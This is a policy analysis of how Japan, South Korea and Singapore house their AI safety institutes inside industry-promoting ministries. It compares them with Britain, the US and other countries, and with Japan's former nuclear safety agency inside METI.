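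The Cabinet Office's April paper adds more serious risks to J-AISI's work. Under its roadmap to fiscal 2028, J-AISI will evaluate whether AI can help make chemical and biological weapons, as well as evaluating it for deepfakes and copyright breaches. J-AISI will also collect cases of AI use in power grids and other infrastructure, where a malfunction could do great harm, and share incident reports with security bodies and the defence ministry. The paper has nothing comparable on loss of control, although the roadmap includes the deployment of artificial general intelligence. The Cabinet Office mentions a British and Canadian fund, worth about 3 billion yen, for research on keeping advanced AI in line with human values, but only as a development abroad.

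J-AISI published most of its guides before it was given its new purpose, so the purpose can't explain its record. The Cabinet Office blames the narrow output on a shortage of people and money. The paper that gave J-AISI its most promotional purpose also contains its most serious plans for testing misuse, which a reader wouldn't expect from the slogan alone.

### South Korea: "no obstacles" and dangerous models

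After the South Korean institute's opening ceremony on 27 November 2024, its first director, Kim Myung-joo, told The Asia Business Daily that there would be "no obstacles when Korean AI companies go global". He described the institute as a partner for companies and not a regulator. It was indeed not a regulator, but saying so was also a reassurance to the companies that had joined its consortium that day.

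Kim planned to help exporters mainly through rules. The institute would discuss safety standards with other countries and argue for Korean views where it could. Kim hoped that the AI Basic Act would be compatible with the European Union's AI Act, which would make it easier for a Korean company to satisfy both. Promoting exports in this way gives the institute an interest in standards that Korean companies can meet, though it doesn't require anyone to judge a product leniently.

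The newspaper's account of the opening divides AI risks into three kinds. The first is technical limits, such as malfunctions, invented answers and bias. The second is loss of control, including AI that copies itself, AI weapons and superintelligence. The third is misuse by people, from hacking to deepfakes. J-AISI's annual report has no category like the second.

Kim's first definite plan was more modest. He said the institute would run evaluations related to deepfakes, because the government had already budgeted for countermeasures in 2025. So available money influenced the initial choice of subject more than the export promise or the list of risks did.

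In October 2025 Kim told the news service MLex that leading safety institutes were shifting their focus from hypothetical threats posed by foundation models to the security risks of malicious use. By then the British and American institutes had changed their names to reflect this. The South Korean institute had counted misuse among the risks when it opened, so the shift changed its priorities more than the range of risks it covered. It still includes loss of control among its concerns, since its tests also cover how agents behave on their own.

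MSIT and the presidential council on AI strategy put growth first in the national AI action plan of February 2026. They call AI a key means to new growth and a better quality of life, and want South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers. They place security under AI infrastructure, where it accounts for three of 11 tasks.

Much of the security work is also industrial policy. MSIT plans to support promising companies that protect AI agents and robots, from research to sales abroad. Small firms are to get tax support for buying Korean AI security products, to reduce the country's reliance on foreign ones. The ministry also plans to raise spending on new security technology, including AI and quantum technology, to about 3% of the whole research budget by the end of 2030. Its planned AI export package includes security along with models, cloud services and power supply.

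Other tasks are protective. By the end of 2026, MSIT is to set up a private-sector-led centre for sharing information about AI threats and a system for continuously checking the country's own AI models. With the privacy regulator, it must also plan measures against agents and robots that malfunction, abuse their permissions or get round policies. A ministry that promotes AI is therefore also responsible for dealing with a practical version of the loss-of-control problem.

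The plan assigns the National Intelligence Service, rather than the safety institute, to prepare for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI might create. The service is to work with MSIT, the disease-control agency, the defence and foreign ministries and the nuclear safety regulator. The safety institute also includes chemical and biological weapons in the scope of its evaluations, so South Korea has at least two public bodies working on this danger. Of the two, only the safety institute answers to MSIT, which funds the national AI model.

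South Korea's institute kept nearly all its results private until mid-2026, so outsiders cannot count its output as they can J-AISI's, but its known work consists largely of tests. Kim made the most business-friendly promise of the three heads, yet his institute seems to have done the most to test for dangerous abilities. The promotional framing shows more clearly in what the institute published, since its one early public result was a comparison that favoured a Korean company.

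### Singapore: a trusted hub and gaps in the science

The Digital Trust Centre, which became Singapore's institute, had openly commercial aims. Its stated objectives are to help industry digitalise and to build a strong pool of talent, so that Singapore remains a "trusted hub in the digital economy". It also aims to develop a trust-technology industry. Its research grants address problems that companies propose and should help to create "a competitive edge" through new intellectual property.

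Lam Kwok Yan, the centre's director, says in his message on its website that trust technology "holds the key" to a safe, transparent and accountable digital world and has "tremendous growth potential". He also promises to use the centre's grant carefully and get the greatest return from it.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute says it will lead the country's evaluation and testing of AI and help to address "gaps in global AI safety sciences", because the science has to keep up with the abilities and risks of AI. This work could benefit anyone in the world, whereas the centre's older aims mainly serve Singapore's economy.

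The old aims remain alongside the new one. On the same page, the institute describes the centre's objectives, including industry digitalisation and the trusted hub, as aligned with its own. It also wants to help organisations, policymakers and researchers deal with risks "while optimising the benefits of AI". IMDA, the lead agency, says there that it fosters growth in technology and media alongside "progressive regulations".

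The Singapore institute's page describes four testing projects, all with foreign institutes. Besides its joint work with Japan, Canada and South Korea, it has tested agents in several languages with its open-source tool Moonshot. It also studies emotional dependence on AI and cognitive offloading (leaving one's thinking to a machine). For Southeast Asian countries, it runs workshops and red-teaming challenges.

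The language tests serve the scientific and commercial aims equally well. Most safety tests are in English, so they can miss failures that affect speakers of Malay or Tamil, which companies selling AI in Southeast Asia also need to know about. The work on emotional dependence is harder to explain commercially, because its findings might reflect badly on products that people use for hours a day. That work is good evidence that NTU researchers choose some subjects for their public value.

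Like J-AISI, the institute has published little on extreme risks. Its page mentions research into how agents' behaviour emerges and grows, which is relevant to loss of control, but the only example given concerns data leaks. The page does not mention weapons. Leaving that work to larger institutes may be sensible, given the institute's limited budget and speciality in languages.

In its April paper, Japan's Cabinet Office grouped Singapore, South Korea and Canada as countries that use open-source tools and research communities to bring AI into society. It contrasted them with Britain and the United States, where the government builds its own testing ability, and with the EU, which works through law. Japan wants to combine the best of all three approaches. The description of the first group fits Singapore, but it fits South Korea less well because the institute there ran many of its tests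 in private.

### Sales argument or condition of use?

One reading of these statements is that governments are turning safety into a way of selling AI. The evidence for this is strongest in Japan. In its March slides, Japan's Cabinet Office said the country should develop trustworthy AI as a national strength and export it to the world. Kenji Hiramoto, one of J-AISI's deputy directors, told Mynavi News in a sponsored interview that early international work on evaluation makes it easier for Japanese vendors to do business abroad. Unusually for a safety official, he also worried that Japanese companies are too cautious, saying they tend to give up on a new technology after a few errors and should look for improvements instead.

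The other reading is that people won't use AI they can't trust, so a safety institute and an industry ministry want the same thing. Hiramoto made this case in the same interview, saying that developers want to innovate without worry, users want to know which products are safe, and both need a sound method of evaluation. He added that common rules would also help Japanese customers use foreign products.

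The Cabinet Office's figures only partly support this reading. In 2024, 27% of people in Japan used generative AI, compared with 60% in Germany, 70% in the United States and 81% in China. But among people in Japan who didn't use it, about 40% said they had no need for it and 39% said they didn't know how. Fewer than 4% mentioned worries about leaks, security or safety, so better testing would do little to persuade the others.

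About 55% of Japanese firms used generative AI in their work, compared with at least 90% in the other three countries, and the Cabinet Office says Japanese firms are more anxious about its risks than American and German ones. The survey covered risks such as leaks of confidential information, wrong answers and copyright breaches. J-AISI's guides address much the same problems, so the argument that safety brings adoption is plausible for business users, though the figures don't show that the guides have persuaded any company to use AI.

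Whether promoting industry and making AI safe are compatible aims depends largely on who is harmed when something goes wrong. A company that buys a care robot or a planning agent suffers much of the harm if it fails, so it has good reason to want a strict test. But a model that helps a stranger make a pathogen or break into a hospital's computers may work perfectly well for its paying customers, so its maker gains few sales from testing for that danger. An institute that judged its success by adoption or investment would have little reason to run such tests.

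J-AISI's published work is mostly about the first kind of harm, as one would expect if the sales argument were shaping it. But a small staff writing general guides would have covered much the same topics, and the Cabinet Office's plans for weapons tests don't fit the sales argument at all. The South Korean institute already tests for the second kind of harm under a ministry that wants to sell Korean AI, so a promotional purpose doesn't rule this work out, but the reason for doing it has to come from somewhere else, such as security agencies or institutes abroad.

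## What have critics and officials said about the arrangement?

The most direct challenge to any of the three hosts came from Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). On 19 December 2025 an LDP subcommittee asked that the Cabinet Office supervise J-AISI jointly with METI. As far as public reports show, this was still only a plan eleven months later. The LDP wanted more staff and steadier funding for J-AISI, and didn't object to METI's chip or AI subsidies. In South Korea, civil-society groups complain that MSIT runs AI policy in industry's interest, though the activist who has made their case in most detail doesn't mention the safety institute. Direct criticism of IMDA's double role in Singapore is scarce.

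### The LDP's five requests

The LDP's subcommittee on AI and web3 proposed in an emergency proposal that AI developers commission evaluations before release. Japan's Cabinet Office reproduced the text in the paper of 7 April 2026. Under the proposal, J-AISI would at first rely on other public agencies and private bodies for these evaluations, and later build its own capacity. The subcommittee also wanted J-AISI to get better at evaluating cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders had both begun to use AI.

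The Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*, a set of slides from early 2026, contains the government's early response. The government acted much faster on some requests than on others.

| What the LDP subcommittee asked for | What the government did |
|---|---|
| Increase J-AISI's staff from 30 to 60, with the British institute as the benchmark | Adopted 60 as the target for fiscal 2026 and 100 for fiscal 2028 |
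| Have every ministry lend staff, and those concerned with digital policy several each | Began asking ministries for 13 officials in mid-February 2026 |
| Let J-AISI hire experts itself and pay them more than civil servants | Gave METI and IPA the job of adjusting pay scales and internal rules |
| Make the Cabinet Office a joint supervisor, with regular grants from both it and METI | Listed it as a medium- to long-term task, then noted that it needs a change in the law |
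| Consider holding an AI summit in Japan soon | Aimed for 2028 or later, because Switzerland is to host the 2027 summit |

Only the fourth request concerns the host. The ministers who supervise a Japanese agency such as IPA set its medium-term goals and judge its results. As a joint supervisor, the Cabinet Office would therefore have a say in J-AISI's purpose as well as its funding. At present it can only transfer money for J-AISI to METI, as it did on 30 January 2026.

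The LDP gave practical reasons for this request. J-AISI's work was about to grow, and it needed full-time staff on site and a financial base to pay for them. The LDP saw the Cabinet Office as the natural partner because it is the "command centre" of AI policy. The proposal does not mention Rapidus, GENIAC or a conflict between promoting companies and testing their products. It keeps METI as a supervisor and asks it to pay a regular grant.

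The same subcommittee gave METI a much larger role five months later, in the LDP's white paper *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), dated 19 May. It asked METI to have a Japanese foundation model for robots and other machines ready for real-world tasks by 2029, and to match the world's best models for building AI agents by 2027. It also asked METI to strengthen its support for Japanese software that prepares industrial data for AI.

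The white paper also gives METI safety work. METI is to convene experts on whether AI robots need registration, who is liable for accidents, and what safety standards and certification should apply. It is to work with the transport ministry and specialist AI safety bodies to develop ways of judging the safety of self-driving systems. The LDP would be unlikely to ask for this if it were worried about METI both promoting and checking AI, so it seems to regard METI as too weak to sponsor J-AISI alone, rather than as unsuitable.

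Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi also saw no conflict. On 19 December, she began by linking AI directly to industrial competitiveness and national security. She then asked the METI minister, Ryosei Akazawa, and the minister for AI strategy, Kimi Onoda, to build up J-AISI, and straight afterwards gave Akazawa the job of developing the Japanese foundation model for robots.

### What became of joint supervision

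Ministries discussed J-AISI's future informally between May and July 2025, before the LDP's proposal. The cabinet adopted its basic AI plan four days after the proposal, but the passages on J-AISI quoted in the institute's March 2026 slides don't mention a new supervisor.

In early 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office listed joint supervision among its longer-term tasks. It would work with METI and other ministries on stable funding, and their talks would cover the legal change needed to make the Cabinet Office a supervisor.

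In its April paper, the Cabinet Office brought the question forward, writing that the government needed to examine both joint supervision and steady funding by the end of the spring. By April, strengthening J-AISI was one of six themes in the revision of the basic plan, according to a Cabinet Office discussion paper from that month, and a working group had discussed it at three meetings between 18 February and 30 March.

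The Cabinet Office recorded comments from its consultations, mostly about how J-AISI works. Participants said that J-AISI should set priorities that match its resources and schedule, and that plans to strengthen it should leave room for the national laboratories' varied research. One participant was concerned that there was no place to discuss Japan's position in international talks, and another wanted a permanent forum where J-AISI's partner laboratories could speak frankly. The recorded comments include no objection to METI.

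The cabinet approved the revised plan on 14 July. Jiji Press's Japanese and English reports do not mention joint supervision. Both are short, so the plan may include more detail, but a change of supervisor was evidently not the plan's main news about J-AISI.

In the autumn the debate moved to the law itself. A Cabinet Office working group chaired by Joji Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo, began reviewing the AI Act on 28 October. The news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討*, summarised its papers. The officials running the review proposed four additions to the law:

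- a duty on certain AI companies to take safety measures against specified risks;
- reports from those companies to the government;
- a power to recommend that a company take the necessary measures;
- a power to order it to do so, with penalties for refusing.

On 11 November the group discussed five issues, one of which covered both these duties and powers and the role of J-AISI. The published list has no item on who should supervise the institute. A week later the group presented an outline covering companies whose models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive terrorism. The rules would apply to foreign companies too, with penalties only for failing to report or to obey an order, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported.

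If the government revises the Act, it will have a convenient time to settle the supervision of J-AISI too, and a stronger reason to do so. Companies can now ignore J-AISI's advice, but under the draft its findings could help the government decide whether to issue an order. Some of the companies affected might be building models with METI funding.

The Cabinet Office side may already have gained some influence through a change of ministers. By November 2026 Toshiharu Furukawa was both digital minister and minister for AI strategy, posts that different people had held the previous year. The Digital Agency supervises IPA together with METI, so the minister for AI strategy now has a formal link to J-AISI's host. The gain in influence is inferred from his two titles, and the next reshuffle could undo it. On 10 November Furukawa told reporters that Japan would use J-AISI's knowledge to work more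 closely with other countries on assessing risks and sharing information.

### "Public third party" and other official defences

A Cabinet Office paper describes J-AISI as a neutral public third party, which is the closest thing to an official defence of its position. The paper also lists METI and the Digital Agency as the institute's supervisors, but doesn't explain how the institute can be neutral when METI supports Japanese developers.

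J-AISI more often stresses how many parts of government take part in its work, as in a standard introduction to the institute. This is a fair answer to the claim that METI alone sets the institute's policy, but a weaker one to concerns about funding and employment, which still go through IPA.

METI has its own interest in the success of Japanese AI. In October 2025 slides covering both competitiveness and safety, it said Japan had missed its chance in the internet revolution and now pays heavily for foreign computing, video and advertising services. It put this "digital deficit" at 6.7 trillion yen in 2024 and warned that complete dependence on foreign AI would widen it. This is a possible argument for removing J-AISI from METI's supervision, since a ministry that wants Japanese products to replace foreign ones has a reason to welcome good results for the Japanese ones. Neither the LDP nor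 the Cabinet Office has made that argument in its proposals for J-AISI.

### South Korea: the limits of sitting inside ETRI

South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, announced the institute on 22 May 2024, after the ministers' session of the AI summit in Seoul. According to the newspaper report *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (Daum, 2024), he said innovation by companies such as OpenAI and Google was driving AI forward, but the government could not ignore anxiety about the risks. He gave no reason in that report for choosing ETRI, but he promised work on marking AI-generated content and on international standards, both of which suit an engineering laboratory.

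When the South Korean institute opened six months later, The Asia Business Daily linked its staff shortage to its status as an ETRI affiliate. The British institute had about 130 people at the time, and the newspaper reported that it could attract good staff more easily because it could pay them up to 200 million won a year.

The complaint about the staff shortage is mainly about money, because MSIT could have paid for 130 people inside ETRI. Pay has more to do with the host, because the institute recruits through ETRI and probably can't offer much more than ETRI's other teams get. The newspaper didn't suggest that ETRI or MSIT had interfered with the institute's work. Kim Myung-joo's assurance that day that the institute wasn't a regulator addressed a different concern.

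A separate institute would be one answer to the newspaper's criticism, though the newspaper didn't propose one. MSIT might not need a new statute to create it, since the AI Basic Act already lets the minister designate another body. In that case, the National Assembly would be involved mainly through the budget. ETRI staff would no longer be in the awkward position of judging models built by their colleagues. But the new body would still answer to MSIT, so the change would do little for critics of the ministry.

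### South Korea: a ministry too close to industry

Yeo-kyeong Chang, executive director of the Institute for Digital Rights, objects to the ministry itself. South Korean activists founded the institute, a research and education group, in 2015. Chang explained her objection in an interview in *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*, which the German political foundation Heinrich Böll Stiftung published in 2026. In late March, environmental, women's and digital-rights organisations had formed a coalition, AI Civil Action, which is focusing on the AI Basic Act.

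Chang says MSIT led the drafting of the Act, shut out civil society and produced a law centred on support for the AI industry. The Act provides for assessments of how AI affects basic rights, but she says nobody consulted the National Human Rights Commission about them. She also says MSIT and its affiliated agencies review these assessments without outside scrutiny.

She also criticizes the presidential council on AI strategy, which in her view MSIT runs almost entirely. She says citizens and workers have very few representatives on it, about 80% of its members were men, and bodies such as the gender equality ministry and the Fair Trade Commission were largely left out. Other ministries submit opinions, but she considers the consultation little more than a formality because the ministries in charge focus on industry.

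Chang's best example is care for old people. The government plans to put AI care robots in homes, which would delay moves to nursing facilities that cost the state more and would help the robotics industry grow. She says the planners largely ignored whether the robots would improve care, because the health ministry had little say. She calls on the government to treat AI policy as social policy and to change who makes it.

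The national action plan partly supports Chang's claim, since it makes MSIT responsible for nearly four times as many recommendations as any other ministry. But other bodies are responsible for almost two-thirds of them, so "almost entirely" would overstate MSIT's share of the work. Chang was talking about who runs the council, which the count of recommendations doesn't measure. She is also an advocate whose coalition lost the argument over the Act, though that doesn't make her account of the consultation wrong.

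Chang doesn't discuss the safety institute or criticise its place in ETRI, but her reasoning extends to it. MSIT oversees ETRI, so a test there of a model that MSIT has paid for would have the fault she finds in the rights assessments. As a remedy, Chang wants ministries and citizens whose aims differ from industry's to have a say, whereas Japan's LDP wants to add a supervisor with more authority over AI policy.

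### Complaints about the laws

Much of the criticism in both countries concerns weak or unclear laws and would remain if the institutes moved. Lee reports that in South Korea, companies find the AI Basic Act too burdensome, while civil-society groups think it protects people too little.

The companies mainly object that the Act places extra duties on "high-impact" systems when nobody yet knows exactly which systems those are. In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. Start-ups have the same duties as large firms but lack their legal staff. At least one lawmaker proposed delaying the Act until January 2029, and the government settled on a grace period without fines.

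Critics say the Act's requirements focus on paperwork and do little to make AI systems safe. The largest fine is 30 million won, about 20,000 dollars, compared with 35 million euros under the EU's law. Human rights lawyers say the Act doesn't protect people from impersonation or fraud carried out with AI. The human rights commission warned that the vague decree would leave loopholes.

Lee doesn't blame MSIT's promotional role for these faults. She wants MSIT to define high-impact systems with the ministries that know each sector, and wants higher penalties introduced in stages. But the September 2025 draft of the decree essentially left MSIT to decide which systems count as high-impact, so the ministry that supports AI companies would also decide which of them have extra duties. Lawmakers have boasted that 80 to 90% of the Act is about promoting industry, and Chang makes much the same observation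 as a criticism.

In Japan, members of the working group on the AI Act, unnamed in the minutes, raised similar problems on 28 October. One said that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 works in some places but not others, and that it may be time to make some disclosure compulsory. Another pointed out that the article applies only after someone's rights have been infringed, and asked whether the government could demand reports when there is only a danger of infringement. Others warned that firms would hold back if they couldn't tell whether the law covered them, and that Japanese companies would bear most of the burden if the government couldn't enforce it abroad.

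Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister at the Cabinet Office who opened that meeting, said it was no longer enough to ask whether regulation should be tighter or looser. Neither he nor the members quoted in the news site's summary raised METI's supervision of J-AISI. Better powers to obtain information would help J-AISI whichever body hosted it, since companies can currently refuse to have their models tested.

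### Singapore

There has been little public debate in Singapore about its institute. IMDA and its minister, Josephine Teo, treat promoting industry and hosting the safety institute as compatible, but this leaves open what IMDA would do if a safety test found problems with a product it supports.

The lack of criticism is weak evidence that the arrangement works. Singapore's institute hasn't published an assessment of a Singaporean product, so no company or campaigner has had a reason to accuse IMDA of softening one. The institute also has a fixed five-year grant, so it doesn't have to argue for money in public every year, as J-AISI and its supporters do.

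Some of the objections made elsewhere apply to Singapore more than others. A critic like Chang could object that one agency both promotes and regulates the technology, which is truer of IMDA than of IPA or ETRI. The LDP's complaint that the host lacks enough authority applies less to IMDA, which already leads on AI governance and can negotiate with foreign governments. The Asia Business Daily's point about salaries may not apply at all, because the researchers work for a university.

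### How well the officials' replies hold up

Speed was a strong argument for these hosts at the start. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered J-AISI's creation in December 2023, and it opened the following February. Its deputy director Kenji Hiramoto told Mynavi News that setting it up took about a month and a half, which was possible because the government was already writing its guidelines for AI businesses. A new agency would have needed a law and its own offices, accounts and personnel rules. But a quick start doesn't justify keeping the same host nearly three years later. The remaining argument is that moving J-AISI now would be difficult while it is trying to double its staff.

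The second reply is that these hosts already employ technical people. Hiramoto, who also heads IPA's Digital Infrastructure Center, said that ministries made policy while specialists from companies, public agencies and national laboratories handled the technology. In the same interview, a sponsored article from early 2026, he said that J-AISI had about 20 full-time staff and 10 who also had other jobs, and that foreign counterparts admired how much they produced. The Cabinet Office, however, found that J-AISI couldn't yet evaluate models itself. ETRI could also lend staff immediately, but nearly two years later the Korean institute still had only six technical evaluators. Evidently, a host with many engineers doesn't supply many evaluators unless someone pays the engineers to change jobs.

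A ministry that deals with industry has the advantage of links with companies, but a critic of J-AISI's host would worry about those same links. Moving J-AISI closer to the Cabinet Office would not do much to loosen them. The Cabinet Office's working group on the AI Act has seven members, including the chief executive of ABEJA, which takes part in GENIAC, and a representative of Keidanren, the main business federation. On 11 November the group heard from NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Sakana AI is also in GENIAC, and NTT and SB Intuitions help J-AISI develop its evaluation tool. The group has to hear from developers to write a workable law, but J-AISI would meet many of the same firms under either supervisor.

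The best argument for involving the Cabinet Office is coordination, and the LDP relied on it. METI can't tell the defence or health ministry to lend staff or share information, whereas the Cabinet Office serves a headquarters that the Prime Minister leads. But J-AISI already complains that its many members' rules slow its responses. A third supervisor for its work would give it more officials to consult, and the LDP didn't say in its proposal who would decide if the Cabinet Office and METI disagreed.

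## What do other countries and other industries show about this kind of host?

Britain and the United States also put their AI institutes in departments that promote AI, and the British institute has about eight times the budget of the American one. A promotional host therefore can't be the only reason the Asian institutes are small. The history of nuclear power is more worrying. Japan kept its reactor safety agency inside METI until the Fukushima disaster of 2011, and a parliamentary inquiry later found that the agency had never been properly independent. Japan, the United States and South Korea have all separated nuclear safety regulation from the bodies that promote nuclear power, but the new regulators still faced some of the same pressures.

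### Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which puts growth first among its four priorities. DSIT's annual report (2026) lists the institute under "technology you can trust", next to online safety for children. By spring 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, made access agreements with the major developers and hired over 100 technical staff.

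DSIT also does much of Britain's AI promotion. It has announced five AI Growth Zones to attract investment, and in November 2025 it set up a Sovereign AI unit with up to £500 million. The UK government calls the unit a venture fund, and its first equity investment was in Callosum, an AI infrastructure company. DSIT has also published a plan to back British firms that develop AI chips. In May 2026 DSIT (2026) asked Parliament for another £150.3 million for its digital economy work, mainly for public AI computing and Sovereign AI, including shares in start-ups. DSIT therefore invests in AI companies and runs the body that tests AI, much as IPA owns part of Rapidus and houses J-AISI.

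The British institute's funding is unusually steady. DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the next four years, to maintain current operations. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (The Straits Times) reports that the government promised a further £120 million in October 2026, equal to half of the four-year plan. The Asian sums are smaller or less regular. J-AISI received a one-off 8.8 billion yen, worth about £44 million at the Japanese Cabinet Office's exchange rate, and Singapore's centre has an average of S$10 million a year for all its work.

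Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the £240 million for Britain's institute comes out of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, which also pays for Sovereign AI and a twentyfold expansion of public computing power. That is 12% of the plan, while J-AISI's share of the AI measures in Japan's fiscal 2025 supplementary budget was 2%. Britain also spends on AI through its research councils, so the institute's share of all public AI money is below 12%.

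### The United States

The foreign department most like METI is the US Department of Commerce. It contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has housed the American institute since 2024. NIST's mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness (House Science Committee, 2026), and its organisation chart includes an office for chip research (NIST, 2025). The Commerce Department has also awarded billions of dollars in subsidies for chip factories, and in August 2025 the government used chip grants to acquire about 10% of Intel. So Japan isn't the only country where one ministry both subsidises chipmakers and houses the AI testers.

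US House members (2026), asking for more money for NIST, said the American centre was allocated $10 million of the agency's $55 million for AI work. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, presented NIST's request to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, while NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole would shrink by about 14%. In late November 2026 the centre was still getting about $10 million a year, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

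| | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Host | DSIT, as part of the department itself | NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department |
| Money | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year; £120 million more promised | About $10 million a year; $28 million requested for fiscal 2027 |
| Staff | Over 200, with more than 100 in technical work | About 30 in 2024; about 60 by a Japanese count of March 2026 |
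| Access to models | Agreements with the major developers, including for tests before release | Agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others for tests before release |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Access to models depends on goodwill in both countries, and the British institute also needs the goodwill of a foreign government. In October, Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share models with the British testers until American authorities had assessed them. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain had kept its early access after talks with the US government, and that the institute could also examine Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Argon. J-AISI and the Korean institute would face the same problem with American models, whichever ministry hosted them.

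### Why the British institute grew

Prime ministers have backed the British institute from the beginning. Rishi Sunak's government gave its forerunner, a taskforce that reported to him, £100 million in 2023. Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026, has publicly relied on the institute. On 30 November its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that today's safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham announced the same day that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

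The institute also had a personal link to the Prime Minister through Jade Leung, who until the end of September was both his adviser on AI and the institute's chief technology officer. In the British Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Narayan credits her with building up the institute and establishing the AI Growth Zones. One official thus worked on both safety and promotion, and from the outside, the institute appears to have gained influence from it.

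Political support could also explain the American and Japanese cases. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails on AI, and the American centre has stayed small and had unstable leadership. CyberScoop's *CAISI* reports that one director left after three months, and CIO Dive noted worries in 2025 about proposed cuts and staff departures at NIST. J-AISI's funding jumped under a prime minister who wanted it to match the British institute's 200 staff.

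Home-grown AI companies explain less of the difference between the institutes. Google DeepMind's headquarters in London gives the British institute a local pool of researchers to hire from, which Tokyo and Seoul can't match. But the United States has more leading developers than any other country, and its centre's budget is about an eighth of the British institute's.

Pay probably matters more. Japan's Cabinet Office notes that the British institute has recruited professors and former Google and OpenAI staff, and gives its target as 300 people. The institute can pay technical specialists far more than ordinary civil servants. The American centre has trouble competing with private employers, and J-AISI is still waiting for new pay rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor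 a research centre run by an outside organisation under contract, which normally allows more flexible hiring. The laboratory would both identify security risks and promote American AI products abroad, so the federation wants a stronger body without separating the two tasks.

The British institute is also closer to ministers because it is part of DSIT itself, whereas J-AISI, the Korean institute and the American centre are each units inside another agency or laboratory that has its own budget to defend. This difference between hosts is unrelated to whether they promote industry. It would fit the Japanese ruling party's complaint that J-AISI needs a stronger supervisor. But the five countries differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much each cause matters.

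A large budget doesn't make the British institute independent of industry either. In the press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, UK ministers announced £5.6 million from OpenAI and further support from Microsoft for the Alignment Project, the institute's research fund for keeping AI systems under control. OpenAI's contribution is less than a tenth of the institute's annual budget, so the institute could manage without it, but OpenAI is one of the companies whose models it tests. The letter of 30 November described the limits of the companies' safety methods frankly, but the Prime Minister had asked the institute to publish it, so it was an easier test of independence than a finding that DSIT didn't want published would be.

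### Canada, Australia and France

Canada and Australia chose similar hosts. Canada opened its institute in November 2024 under its innovation and industry department, with C$50 million over five years. That was about 2% of a C$2.4 billion AI package, most of which was for computing power, and the share is close to J-AISI's. Australia announced its institute in November 2025, inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, with about A$30 million. Both sums are far below Britain's.

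France set up INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, in early 2025 without creating a new legal body. INESIA links four existing organisations: the national cybersecurity agency, the computing research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a government group of digital experts. The secretariat for defence and national security, which works for the Prime Minister, steers it jointly with the economy ministry's directorate for business. This is the nearest foreign parallel to the plan for METI and the Cabinet Office to supervise J-AISI together. INESIA has published little by which to judge the model, but it shows that a government can give a security office and an industry office equal standing without passing a law.

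Murakami's May 2026 slides also list the European Union's AI Office, which the European Commission set up in May 2024. The office encourages the use of AI, works on safety and helps enforce the EU's AI Act. Like IMDA in Singapore, it combines promotion with regulatory power.

### New names under the same hosts

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The institute stayed within DSIT, but its focus shifted from whether models are transparent, robust and reliable towards serious misuse, such as cyberattacks, chemical weapons and crime. Ministers said it would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech.

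The American change had a more commercial purpose. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Dept to Reorganize AI Safety Institute to Advance AI Development*. The Commerce Department made the centre industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research. MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the institute's core mission would continue under the new name. By November 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

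In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five areas of work for the centre, starting with the spread of AI through the American economy and then support for the use of American AI abroad. The other three are tracking competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. In the June budget request, Gates and Szakal likewise justified the extra $17 million partly by America's "technological and marketplace dominance". But the money would also pay for testing commercial systems for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and for examining Chinese models.

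The American wording is at least as promotional as J-AISI's aim of making Japan the easiest place to develop AI, and officials in both countries combined such language with serious tests for misuse. The British and American bodies kept their hosts while their purposes changed, so the changes came from their governments. Governments may find it easier to rewrite a safety body's purpose if its host already promotes industry, but the British example shows that the new purpose can be closer to security.

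### Nuclear safety inside METI

Before 2011, Japan ran reactor safety much as it now runs J-AISI. METI's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy promoted nuclear power, and from January 2001 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which reviewed applications and inspected plants, was attached to that agency. NISA's officials belonged to METI and could move between safety and promotion posts. A Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office double-checked NISA's reviews.

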